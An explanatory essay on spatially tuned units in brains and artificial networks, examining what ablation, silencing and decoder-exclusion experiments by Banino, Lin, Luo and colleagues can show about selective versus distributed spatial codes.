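# Whether ablation experiments reveal if networks use distributed or selective codes for space

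## Spatially tuned units, two kinds of code, and ways of removing units

Some nerve cells in the brains of rats, mice and other mammals are active mainly when the animal is in a certain place, faces a certain way or stands near a wall. Artificial neural networks trained to keep track of position often develop units (single artificial neurons) that behave in much the same way. These spatially tuned cells and units may hold whatever the brain or network has learned about space, or that knowledge may be spread over the whole population, with the tuned units just being the easiest to describe. The obvious test seems to be an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove the spatially tuned units from a network and measure how much worse it gets at navigating. Researchers have run many such experiments but disagree about what the results mean.

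### Cells and units that respond to space

Jeffery (2023), in *Symmetries and asymmetries in the neural encoding of 3D space*, counts three types of cell as canonical. A place cell fires when the animal enters one particular region, called the cell's place field. Neuroscientists first found place cells in the rat hippocampus, which matters for both memory and navigation. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces one particular direction, wherever it is. A grid cell has many firing fields, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

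Border cells fire most when the animal is near the edge of its enclosure. They lie among grid and head-direction cells in the medial entorhinal cortex. Marcoccia, Chiacchierini and Campolongo (2026), in *Coordinating Cognition*, describe the entorhinal cortex as the main cortical gateway to the hippocampus. Band cells fire in parallel stripes, so their pattern repeats in one direction across the floor, while a grid cell's pattern repeats in several.

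Most entorhinal cells fit none of these descriptions. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues called these heterogeneous cells in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021). They found that the cells' responses were as consistent from one mouse to another as those of grid cells, so the cells aren't noisy or broken.

Many of the artificial counterparts come from networks trained on path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) writes the internal code for position x as g(x), so a step Δx has to turn g(x) into g(x + Δx).

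In 2018 Banino, Barry and colleagues, in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, trained a recurrent network (one whose activity at each moment feeds into the next) on simulated rat paths through a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received the starting position and heading, then only speed and rate of turning, and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells. After a 15-second path its position error averaged 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. A layer of 512 units sat between the recurrent part and the outputs. Training set no targets for these units, and 129 of them (25.2%) became grid-like. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells, 8.7% resembled border cells, and a few resembled place cells. No grid units appeared without dropout, a training method that here set a random half of the layer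 to zero at every time step.

The mix of spatially tuned units depends on the network and the task. The networks in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) have grid-like, border and direction-tuned units. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* has place-like output units and boundary-tuned recurrent units but no grid units. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid and place fields develop together in a network that learns to predict its next observation. Even networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs contain units that pass the usual tests for place, heading and border tuning.

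Many units respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. In the navigating agent of *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, 65.8% of units responded to position and landmark together, 22.9% responded to the same region of space across different environments, and 6.4% responded next to a landmark wherever it stood. Of the 129 grid units that Banino and colleagues found, the responses of 14 also varied with heading. Sorting units into types therefore imposes boundaries on tuning that varies fairly continuously.

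### How a unit earns its label

The experimenter runs the network along many paths, divides the floor into small squares and the possible headings into ranges of directions, and averages each unit's activity in every square and range. Each unit's label depends on a score computed from those averages.

For heading, the usual score is the length of the resultant vector. Each slice i of the compass becomes an arrow that points along its heading αᵢ and has a length equal to the unit's mean activity there, βᵢ. The score adds up the arrows and divides by the total activity:

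R = √[(Σ βᵢ cos αᵢ)² + (Σ βᵢ sin αᵢ)²] / Σ βᵢ

For activity that never goes below zero, R is 1 when all of it falls in one direction and 0 when the arrows cancel. Take a unit with activity 5 facing north and activity 1 facing east, south and west. East and west cancel, north minus south leaves 4, and the total activity is 8, so R is 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that is equally active facing north and south, and silent otherwise, has an R of 0 even though its activity is clearly tuned to direction. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar unit, whose activity rises and falls periodically as the agent turns but whose resultant vector is short.

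The border score compares b, the mean activity near a wall, with c, the mean activity in the centre:

border score = (b − c) / (b + c)

Banino and colleagues compute the border score for each of the four walls and keep the highest value. A unit three times as active along one wall as in the centre scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which is the usual threshold.

The grid score measures how closely a unit's activity map matches the symmetry of a triangular lattice. The experimenter correlates the map with shifted copies of itself, which for a triangular lattice gives a central peak surrounded by a ring of six. Rotating the ring by 60 or 120 degrees lines the peaks up again, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees moves them into the gaps. The score is the correlation between the original and rotated patterns at 60 and 120 degrees minus the correlation at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. Banino and colleagues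 subtract the highest value in the second set from the lowest in the first. According to Nayebi and colleagues, a cell typically counts as a grid cell if its score is above 0.3.

Place tuning has no score quite so standard. Some researchers count a unit's firing fields and set limits on their size. Others compute spatial information in bits, which measures how much a unit's activity narrows down the position:

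I = Σ pᵢ (aᵢ/ā) log₂(aᵢ/ā)

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent in square i, aᵢ is the unit's mean activity there and ā is its mean activity over the whole floor. If an agent spends equal time in the four quarters of an arena, a unit active in only one quarter scores 2 bits, a unit equally active in two quarters scores 1 bit, and one equally active everywhere scores 0. A compact field and scattered patches covering the same area get the same score, so a heterogeneous unit can easily outscore one with a compact field.

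All of these thresholds are conventions, and even those with a statistical basis depend on the experimenter's choices. Banino and colleagues divided each unit's activity map into its separate fields, shuffled the fields at random 100 times, and set the threshold at the score reached by the top 5% of shuffled maps. Averaged over units, this threshold was 0.37 for grid scores and 0.50 for border scores. A unit with a grid score of 0.33 is therefore heterogeneous under their rule but a grid unit under the 0.3 rule. Their cut-off for heading, R above 0.47, comes from a significance test at the 1% level with direction divided into 20 bins. With 40 bins, the same test would have put the cut-off near 0.34. The labels can still be useful, but the experimenter partly decides which units count as grid units, and therefore which units are removed when an experiment ablates them.

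### Selective and distributed codes

In a selective code, a few dedicated units represent each value of a variable. For example, one small group of units represents the north-east corner, and another represents the spot beside the door. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many units represents each value, and each unit helps represent many values.

Dorrell and Whittington explain the drawback of each kind of code for a system that has to path integrate. With one place cell per position, updating is easy because the active cell and the step together determine which cell comes next, but the code needs a cell for every position. Cells with several fields each can give every position its own combination, and there are far more combinations than cells. However, one active cell no longer identifies the animal's position, so the update has to work on whole combinations.

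Grid cells have features of both kinds of code. They are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. Within a module, the active cell and the step taken determine which cell is active next. Identifying a position requires a combination of active cells, one from each module.

"Spatially tuned" and "selective" are therefore different properties. A grid cell is among the most clearly tuned neurons, but it fires at many places and identifies a position only in combination with other cells. By the definition above, a population of grid cells is a distributed code made of tuned units. Much of the argument about ablation assumes that tuned units and selective codes go together, which is often reasonable for place cells but not for grid cells.

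Arguments about coding also tend to run together three questions that can have three different answers.

- How many units respond to each value? This is about tuning, and activity maps answer it.
- How many units carry information about the value? This is about what someone could recover from the activity. The tool for it is a decoder, a model (usually a linear regression) that the experimenter trains to read position or heading from the units.
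- How many units does the network read? This is about whether later stages of the network, through their actual connections, make any use of the information.

*Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) describes a heading network of 100 units, 12 of them inactive. The other 88 all developed tuning to heading in combination with turning speed, yet two dimensions captured 91% of the variance in the population's activity. The units were largely redundant, meaning that they repeated the same information, so a decoder could probably recover it from a small fraction of them even though all 88 were tuned. Neither the tuning curves nor the two dimensions show how many of those units the network itself depends on.

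A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a decoder can recover an agent's position from an object-recognition network that nobody trained to report position. The decoder's success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

### Ways of taking units out

Experimenters remove units in several ways, and each way holds different things fixed.

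The oldest way of removing units is the lesion, the destruction of brain tissue. Calton, Stackman and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Place Cell Instability after Lesions of the Head Direction Cell Network*, damaged areas of the rat brain that contain head-direction cells and then recorded place cells in the hippocampus. Other lesion experiments measure behaviour, such as how well the animal finds its way back to a goal. A lesion destroys every cell in the area, whatever its tuning. In the medial entorhinal cortex, that would include grid, border, head-direction and heterogeneous cells. The animal also keeps learning afterwards, so the surviving tissue may change before anyone tests it.

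Silencing is the nearest equivalent in an artificial network. The experimenter fixes a unit's activity, usually at zero, while the network runs, leaves the trained weights unchanged, and measures the network's own performance, such as its position error, reward or training loss. Papers often call this a lesion too, but usage varies. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* uses "lesion" and "silence" for two different operations. Lesioning zeroes the unit's internal state as the network runs, while silencing lets the layer compute its activity undisturbed and then alters a copy of the result.

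That distinction matters because a unit in a recurrent network both helps drive the other recurrent units and feeds the output, and zeroing its activity removes both influences. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) includes an experiment that separates them in a network whose task was to stop at the right point along a track. For each unit in turn, the experimenters cut its connections to the other recurrent units, left its connections to the output layer intact, and measured how far along the track the peak in stopping probability moved.

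Exclusion with refitting changes only the decoder and leaves every unit's activity as it was. The experimenter records the activity of all the units, withholds some of them, trains a new decoder on the rest, and measures its error at positions it was not trained on. This tests whether the remaining units contain enough information for a newly trained decoder to estimate position. In silencing, by contrast, the later stages of the network lose input from the silenced units but keep the weights they learned when those units were active.

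A fourth option, permuting a unit's output weights, keeps the unit active but randomly shuffles its outgoing weights among the units it projects to. The unit's response to its inputs and the overall strength of its output stay the same, at least until the altered signals return through a recurrent loop. The effect on performance then shows whether it matters which target gets which weight. Silencing the unit can't isolate this because it also removes drive that the rest of the network may need to stay in its normal range. However, a permuted unit sends its targets misleading signals, which may do more damage than silence. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole network, shuffling the weights over a fixed set of connections.

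### The random-removal control and the naive inference

Suppose an experimenter silences a quarter of a network's units, all of them grid-like, and performance drops by a third. This drop alone doesn't show that grid-like units are especially important, because removing any quarter of the units might have had the same effect. The standard remedy is a random-removal control, in which the experimenter removes the same number of units, chosen without regard to tuning, and compares the drops in performance.

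*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* reports an ablation experiment on a model of active vision with 4,096 units. Zeroing 22 units that coded position independently of gaze direction raised the training loss significantly. Zeroing 22 random units made no notable difference, so the number of units removed cannot explain the effect.

The 22 chosen units were also significantly more active than the average unit. The paper takes this as further evidence of their importance, because a network trained to save energy would not keep units active without some benefit. That is reasonable, but the control matched the targeted units in number but not in activity, so removing 22 equally active units of some other kind could conceivably have impaired the network as much.

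One random draw of units is also not enough, since it may include a few unusually important ones by chance. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* therefore repeated the selection 50 times per agent for each type of unit.

Studies also differ in how they choose units for the random comparison. Nayebi and colleagues drew theirs only from units below the tuning threshold. Banino and colleagues silenced the quarter of units with the highest grid scores and compared this with silencing a random quarter, but they excluded strongly heading-tuned units from the random draw. The random quarter still includes some grid units, which shrinks the contrast between the two conditions. Sparing the heading-tuned units makes the random removal milder, which widens the contrast.

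When an ablation experiment has a control, most readers tend to conclude that the code is selective if removing the tuned units does much more harm than removing the same number of others. They take this to mean that the tuned units carried the knowledge of space. If removing the tuned units does little harm, or no more than random removal, they conclude that the knowledge was spread across the population and the code is distributed. This naive inference uses a measurement of how much a network or a decoder loses when certain units are removed to support a claim about how many units code each place.

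## The case that selective units carry the spatial code

The first argument for tuned units is that later stages of the network can use their signal more easily. Suppose a later stage must detect that the agent has reached its goal. If one place unit is active only at the goal, a single strong connection from that unit is enough. In a distributed code, the later stage has to respond to particular units being active together. Dorrell and Whittington point out that a linear decoder can't do this, so the code needs further nonlinear processing before later stages can use it.

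They also compare codes under different conditions, assuming that activity never goes below zero and has a fixed overall size. Place-like tuning is best when there are more units than positions to distinguish, whatever else the network has to do. Grid tuning is best only when units are scarce and the network must path integrate.

On this view, place units form a selective code. The claim is weaker for grid units, which form a distributed code among themselves. Its defenders hold that grid units together carry most of the spatial code and that the heterogeneous units around them matter less.

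### Computing the way to a goal from grid units

Grid units are particularly attractive for navigation because a network could use them to compute the direction and distance to a remembered goal. Banino and colleagues call this vector-based navigation. The network compares the grid activity at its current position with the activity it stored at the goal, one grid spacing at a time, and then combines the results.

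For example, two grid modules might encode position along an east–west line, one repeating every 30 cm and the other every 40 cm. Each module's activity gives only the remainder after dividing the position by the module's repeat distance. The agent is 25 cm from the west wall, and the goal is 75 cm from the same wall.

| Spacing | Agent's remainder | Goal's remainder | Goal minus agent | Displacements under 60 cm that fit |
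|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 25 | 15 | −10, equivalent to 20 | −40, −10, 20, 50 |
| 40 cm | 25 | 35 | 10 | −30, 10, 50 |

Only 50 appears in both rows, so the goal is 50 cm to the east. The pair of remainders repeats every 120 cm, the smallest distance divisible by both spacings, so the answer is unique for any goal less than 60 cm away. In a noise-free code, adding a third module with a 50 cm spacing would increase the repeat distance to 600 cm.

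The same calculation on a north–south line might give 20 cm north. The distance is then √(50² + 20²), or about 54 cm, and the direction is about 22 degrees north of east. The axes of a triangular lattice meet at 60 degrees, which changes the conversion to distance and direction but not the arithmetic with remainders.

If the agent and the goal both move 17 cm east, all four remainders change but the differences stay at −10 and 10. A later stage can therefore learn one rule that works for every pair of places. In this sense, grid units supply a metric. Place units provide no such metric once the agent and the goal are too far apart for any single field to cover both. According to Banino and colleagues, the size of the largest place field limits how far a place-based model can navigate this way.

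Grid units make the problem regular but don't solve it, because the later stage still has to subtract the remainders and find the displacement that fits both.

### Silencing grid-like units in a navigating agent

The best-known test of this idea is the 2018 experiment by Banino and colleagues. It started with the path-integrating network in which 129 of 512 units in one layer became grid-like. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, so neighbouring clusters differed by a factor of about 1.5, as they do in rodents.

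The researchers built a version of this network, with 256 units in the layer, into an agent that navigated from a first-person view. About 21% of the units were grid-like. A second recurrent network, the policy network, chose the agent's actions. At each step it received the layer's current activity, features of the image, the last reward and the last action. It also received the goal code, a stored copy of the layer's activity from the agent's last arrival at the goal. If the theory is right, the policy network should learn to compare the layer's current activity with the goal code.

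The agent searched a 2.5-metre square arena for an unmarked goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and was moved to a random new position. It averaged 289 points per 90-second episode, against 238 for an agent that received the true activity of simulated place and head-direction cells. Another agent had the same grid network, but its policy network received that network's predictions of place and head-direction activity instead of the activity of the layer containing the grid-like units. It did substantially worse than the first agent in more complex mazes. This fits the claim that the format of the signal matters, although the predictions may also have contained less information than the layer that produced them.

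Two further tests involved the whole goal code. When the researchers replaced it with the layer's activity from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled there, much as researchers have redirected mice by stimulating place cells. An agent trained without any goal code scored 123, close to the 112 of a standard agent with no spatial code. The goal code clearly guided the agent, but it also included heading-tuned, border and heterogeneous units, so neither test isolates the effect of the grid-like ones.

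In the silencing experiment, the researchers first trained an agent while zeroing a random 20% of its goal code, reselected every 100 training steps, so that the policy network would cope with missing input. They then silenced 64 of the 256 units in the best-performing agent's goal code for 100 episodes per condition.

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The quarter with the highest grid scores | 126.1 |
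| A random quarter, sparing strongly heading-tuned units | 152.5 |
| 64 units with several patchy fields but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

The main text describes the 152.5 as the result of silencing non-grid units, but the supplement by Banino and colleagues describes it as the result of silencing a random quarter of the units. This discrepancy matters little because the two controls agree to within a point. The patchy units came from a pool of 174 that had between 3 and 13 fields each, the same range as the grid-like units, so having many fields can't explain the difference.

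They also tried to decode the distance to the goal from the policy network. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.45 after random silencing and 0.38 after grid silencing. This difference is arguably better evidence for the theory than the score, because the theory predicts a drop in this particular quantity.

The effect on performance was modest. Silencing the grid-like units lowered the score by 26.4 points, which is 17% of the control score, or between two and three goal arrivals per episode. The reported effect size, which is the gap divided by the typical spread between episodes, was 0.38, so the spread was about 70 points. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random episode with these units silenced would beat a random control episode about 39% of the time.

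The estimate is also less precise than reported. Banino and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42 for the effect size. With 100 episodes per condition, the formula in their supplement yields a standard error of about 0.14, and so an interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.66. The effect is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to fairly large. All the episodes also came from one agent.

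Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the agent had practised with an incomplete goal code, an opportunity that animals with lesions usually don't get. They may well be right, but the comparison leaves out the same agent with its goal code intact, so it is hard to judge how small the effect was. The other agents' scores in this arena give a rough guide. With its grid-like quarter silenced, the agent scored 126, barely above the 123 of the agent trained with no goal code, so the silencing may have removed nearly all the benefit of having one. But if the intact agent scored anywhere near 289, silencing a random quarter also removed most of that benefit, and the choice of units made only a limited difference.

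The researchers silenced units only in the stored goal code, which left the agent's running estimate of its own position intact. The experiment therefore did not test whether grid-like units are needed for path integration. It did show that, in one agent, the units with the highest grid scores contributed more to finding a goal than the same number of other units.

It is less certain why the grid-like units contributed more, because neither control matched the silenced units for activity or reliability. In the original network, the activity maps of grid-like units stayed stable late in training, while those of heading-tuned units did not. The top quarter by grid score may have been the agent's most reliable position signals, and their lattice pattern may have contributed little to their effect.

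### Shuffling the outputs of the most informative units

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, report a much larger effect in an agent with place-like units. Their agent learned to find an invisible reward in a virtual 19-by-19-tile maze from first-person images. The network reduced each image to 16 features, of which only about 2.5% were active on average, to imitate the sparse activity in one part of the hippocampus. An active feature set off a wave of activity along its own fixed chain of 71 units, which gave the agent a short memory of what it had seen. Two trained layers of 128 units each then used the activity of all the chains to choose an action. Units in the first of these layers developed localised place fields.

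The researchers ranked the units in that layer by spatial information and permuted the output weights of 32 of them, a quarter of the layer. Permuting the weights of the 32 units with the least spatial information did not impair navigation, and the agent reached the goal every time, in 1,065 frames on average. Permuting those of the 32 units with the most spatial information reduced the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average path to 2,794 frames.

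The agent still nearly always arrived, but it took more than two and a half times as long. Failed episodes don't account for the increase, because even if every failure counted as the maximum of 7,200 frames, the successful episodes must have averaged about 2,570 frames.

Lin and colleagues present the result as a test of whether spatial information causes behaviour. The difficulty is that their measure of spatial information, in bits per time step, also depends on how active a unit is:

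I = Σ pᵢ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ/ā)

Unlike the usual measure, this one doesn't divide by the mean activity ā. For example, a unit might be active in one quarter of the maze and silent everywhere else. An activity of 1 in that quarter gives a score of 0.5 bits per step, and an activity of 4 gives 2 bits per step, although the unit's activity narrows down the position equally well in both cases. The usual measure gives 2 bits for both.

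The top 32 units are therefore likely to be more active than the bottom 32, some of which may hardly be active. A silent unit sends nothing to its targets, so permuting its weights has no effect, whatever code the network uses. Permuting the weights of very active units sends strong misleading signals, which could disrupt the agent even if the units' spatial tuning were unimportant.

Lin and colleagues report no matching for activity and no random control. They give a single figure for each condition and don't indicate how much it varies between shuffles. Permuting 32 random units, and 32 equally active units with little spatial information, would have done much to settle the question. The experiment shows only that the agent relied far more on one quarter of the layer than on another, and that the more important quarter scored high on a mixture of spatial tuning and activity.

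### Do grid-like units emerge naturally?

The grid version of this view gets much of its appeal from the idea that networks develop grid units on their own when they learn to path integrate. If training keeps producing these units, they are presumably useful. Banino and colleagues retrained their network 100 times from different starting weights and found grid-like units every time, on average 23% of the layer.

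Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks to path integrate. They varied the architecture, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most networks learned the task, with position errors below 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units. The criteria were generous, since a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score, and the search concentrated on settings that had produced grid units before.

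The target, which is the output the network had to reproduce, mattered most. Networks trained to output coordinates developed no grid units, and neither did networks whose targets were simulated place cells with a simple hump of activity. Grid units appeared when each target had a hump surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, and even then only for particular versions of that shape. Dorrell and Whittington explain that these targets vary across the floor mainly at one spacing, so training favours units whose activity rises and falls in waves at that spacing. When activity can't go below zero, the waves tend to combine into a triangular lattice. Real place cells fit the simple hump better, so the targets with a ring are hard to justify biologically.

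Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the width of the targets set the spacing of the grid, and that almost every network developed only one spacing. A single module with a 30 cm spacing gives an unambiguous displacement only up to 15 cm, so a network with one module can't do the vector-based navigation that makes grid units attractive.

The training procedure also affects which spatial patterns units develop. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes grid units in a network that had no memory and navigated by vision alone, so grid units can form without path integration. Triangular lattices appeared only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which caps the size of each change to the weights. Higher learning rates produced four-sided lattices. Banino and colleagues also used gradient clipping, on the weights leading out of the layer where their grid-like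 units appeared.

A separate objection is that those units may not have been grid units at all. Schaeffer and colleagues credit it to Ben Sorscher and his co-authors, who found the patterns indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise. One makes such noise by filling a map with random values and blurring it until the fine detail disappears. This leaves smooth patches of similar size, which in some maps happen to form a roughly hexagonal pattern and give a good grid score.

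The checks in the original experiment don't fully answer this objection. The shuffled maps used to set the grid-score threshold may not reproduce the fairly even spacing that blurring creates. Every retrained network had about 23% of its units classed as grid units, but this doesn't settle the question either, since blurred noise would presumably also pass the test at a steady rate. If the objection is right, the silencing experiment still removed units that the agent relied on more than others, but calling them grid units doesn't explain why it relied on them more.

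Sorscher, Mel and colleagues nevertheless defend the broader idea that path integration can produce grid units. Their paper *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* developed a mathematical account of how grid patterns form. Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reports that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative activity develop hexagonal grid units and fit recordings from the brain significantly better than hand-designed models do.

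The two groups have also answered each other directly. *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) responded to the 11,000-network study. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the claim that networks almost never learn grid tuning unless researchers insert it separately. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

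Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They don't think it matters much that grid units need finely tuned settings, because the brain could have those settings. They regard the unrealistic targets as a more serious problem, but one that later models avoid. Some of the critics later trained a network that developed several grid modules without such targets. It had nonnegative activity and a limited capacity, and its training rewarded it for giving distant places distinct codes and for keeping small distances in the code proportional to distances on the floor. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks which must path integrate and encode position under biological constraints reliably learn grid units, although nobody has established exactly which constraints are necessary.

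One of the journal's reviewers objected to searching for settings that yield grid units while treating those units as evidence of what grid cells are for. The reviewer argued that such a search is biased towards finding grid units, and that other settings might produce other solutions. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they had never found the sensitivity to settings as damning as Schaeffer's group did. But the reviewer seems right about the inference. If researchers choose settings because they produce grid units, the appearance of those units is weak evidence that the task requires them.

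The dispute is about where grid units come from. A network may rely on them or hardly use them, whatever their origin. In some standard recurrent networks that Dorrell and Whittington discuss, grid units emerge during training, but band units appear to do the path integration, and the network can track its position without the grid units.

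## The case that the spatial code is distributed

If a network can track its position without its grid units, those units may be by-products of training. The distributed view holds that the same may be true of place, head-direction and border units. It claims that any sufficiently complex network that processes a spatial scene will contain units that pass the usual tests for spatial tuning, so their presence is no evidence of a spatial function. It also claims that these units contribute no more to the network's representation of space than other units do. If both claims are right, researchers should study the activity of the whole population and stop sorting cells into types.

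### How tuning can arise by chance

As an agent crosses a room, its view changes gradually, and so does the activity of a unit that responds to the view. A map of that activity over the floor has smooth peaks and valleys. Many artificial units stay silent until their input crosses a threshold, which leaves only the tops of the peaks on the map. A unit with one remaining peak looks like a place unit, and one with several scattered peaks looks heterogeneous.

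Real place cells fit this picture well. In small enclosures they have a single bell-shaped field, but in large ones they have several fields of different shapes and sizes. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, reproduced the statistics of these arrangements by generating a smooth random function (a Gaussian process) and keeping only the parts above a threshold. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* goes further, arguing that input connections that learn to carry information about place can't easily explain many place-cell phenomena, and uses untrained random networks instead.

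Cells with randomly placed fields can still form a good code for space, because the set of active cells differs from one spot to the next, and a later stage could learn which spot each set corresponds to. These models therefore support the claim that tuning arises easily, but they don't show that tuned cells are unimportant.

### Position in networks trained to recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) tested both claims on networks that had no spatial task. An agent moved around a square area in a virtual laboratory. At each of 289 locations in a 17-by-17 grid, it captured 24 views, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936 images. The networks processed each image separately, with no information about the agent's movements or previous views.

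The researchers used three networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them. They used two versions of each network, one trained on photographs and one with random weights.

For each layer they examined, the researchers trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall, keeping the networks' own weights fixed. In the main comparison between networks, they trained the decoders on the views from a random 30% of the locations (about 87) and tested them on the rest.

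Location error is expressed as a fraction of the area's width, so an error of 0.05 means the estimate is off by 5% of the width. If this is straight-line distance, always guessing the centre of the grid would give an average error of about 0.4, and guessing at random slightly more than 0.5. All the networks, trained and untrained, did far better than either strategy. The trained VGG-16 did better than the untrained one, and its middle and late layers did better than its early and penultimate layers.

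The untrained networks succeed because, even with random weights, a network tends to turn similar images into similar patterns of activity, and views from neighbouring spots look alike. A decoder can therefore estimate a new location from nearby ones in its training set. All the information comes from the images, which neither of the guessing strategies uses. Comparing the networks with those strategies therefore doesn't show whether the networks make position easier to decode than the raw pixels would.

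Luo and colleagues then scored every unit for spatial tuning. Many units in VGG-16 met the criteria for place, head-direction or border units, and most showed mixed selectivity, often for place and heading. The untrained networks contained such units too. Across layers, they found no clear relationship between the mix of unit types and how well a decoder could recover spatial information.

Their tests were fairly easy to pass. A place field could be any patch from 10 pixels to half the area, or about 3% to 50% of the floor if each pixel is one of the 289 locations. A unit active only in a small patch beside one wall gets the maximum border score of 1 because it has no activity in the centre, even though it responds to a place and not to the wall as a whole. Some of the overlap between types may therefore come from the way units were scored. This makes the count of tuned units less reliable,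 but it also supports the complaint that the labels mean less than neuroscientists assume.

### Excluding units by tuning and by coefficient

To test whether the tuned units mattered, the researchers used exclusion with refitting. They ranked units by one of four scores: the peak activity in their place fields, their number of place fields, the strength of their heading tuning or their border score. They then excluded increasing shares of the highest-ranked units, each time measuring the refitted decoder's error for the matching variable, such as heading when they excluded the most heading-tuned units.

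They also ranked units by the size of their coefficients in the original decoder. A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a large coefficient usually means that the decoder relies heavily on that unit.

| Units excluded | Decoding error after refitting |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest tuning scores | Little change, even with a large share excluded |
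| The same number at random | Little change |
| Those with the largest coefficients | Marked increase, which grew with the share excluded, though decoding was still possible |

Luo and colleagues conclude that highly tuned units contribute no more than randomly selected units, and that spatial information is spread widely across the network.

The coefficient ranking is partly circular, because it selects units for their importance to a decoder and then measures how much worse decoding gets without them. It is still a valuable check, because it shows that excluding certain units does impair decoding. If excluding units never impaired decoding, the result for tuned units would be uninformative.

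The most tuned units were dispensable, but the units with the largest coefficients were not. This is because a tuning score describes a unit on its own, while a coefficient also depends on what the other units contribute. Three units are enough to produce both results. Suppose an agent stands at the west end (p = 0) or the east end (p = 1) of a corridor, and its heading adds a signal h that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

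| Unit | Activity | Average at west end | Average at east end | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p + h | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | p + h | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | h | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The decoder adds half of A to half of B and subtracts C, which leaves exactly p. It splits the weight evenly between A and B because it penalizes large coefficients, as the decoders in the experiment do.

A and B are the only units tuned to position, but when A is excluded, the refitted decoder gives B a coefficient of 1 and is still right every time. C has no position tuning, yet excluding it leaves the decoder with only p + h. Values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common at both ends of the corridor, so the decoder is right only half the time on those values, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. C matters because the decoder uses it to cancel out the effect of heading on A and B.

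The same thing could easily happen in a network where most units respond to place and heading together. But coefficients also depend on scale. A unit whose activity varies over a narrow range needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence, so the ranking may partly reflect how active the units were. Luo and colleagues don't describe any rescaling that would rule this out.

The comparison between excluding tuned units and excluding random units also has less power than it seems, because most units had some spatial tuning. Suppose 80 out of 100 units are tuned. Excluding the 25 most tuned leaves 55 tuned units among 75, or 73%. Excluding 25 at random leaves about 60 among 75, or 80%. These proportions are so close that it is not surprising if the decoding errors are similar too.

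The researchers also excluded each type separately, so the place units were still available when they excluded the border units, except for units that were both. A stricter test would have excluded every unit that met any of the criteria and compared the result with that of excluding the same number of units at random. But if nearly all the units were tuned, too few would remain for a useful test.

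It is also not entirely clear how the random control was chosen. The journal version describes a selection made without regard to tuning, but in a short conference version, Luo and colleagues describe choosing at random among the spatial units of each type. That control would compare strongly tuned units with less strongly tuned ones and leave out the untuned units. The conference version also calls the exclusions "lesions", although the researchers retrained the decoders each time.

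Finally, the image depends on only three numbers (the agent's two coordinates and its heading), and the decoder reads them from a large population of units, so it could probably lose many units of any kind without much harm. The experiment still shows that units with lower tuning scores also carry decodable spatial information.

### The reviewers' objections and the null model

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an editorial assessment that called the findings important but the evidence incomplete.

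One reviewer suspected that the room made the task too easy. Its walls had strong oriented features that differed from view to view, so simple visual filters might have been enough to identify the agent's position. The same reviewer noted that place and head-direction cells in rodents keep their tuning in the dark, while the tuned units in these networks should lose theirs. This is a serious problem for any claim that vision alone explains the rodent cells, but less so for the narrower claim that vision alone can produce units that pass the same tests.

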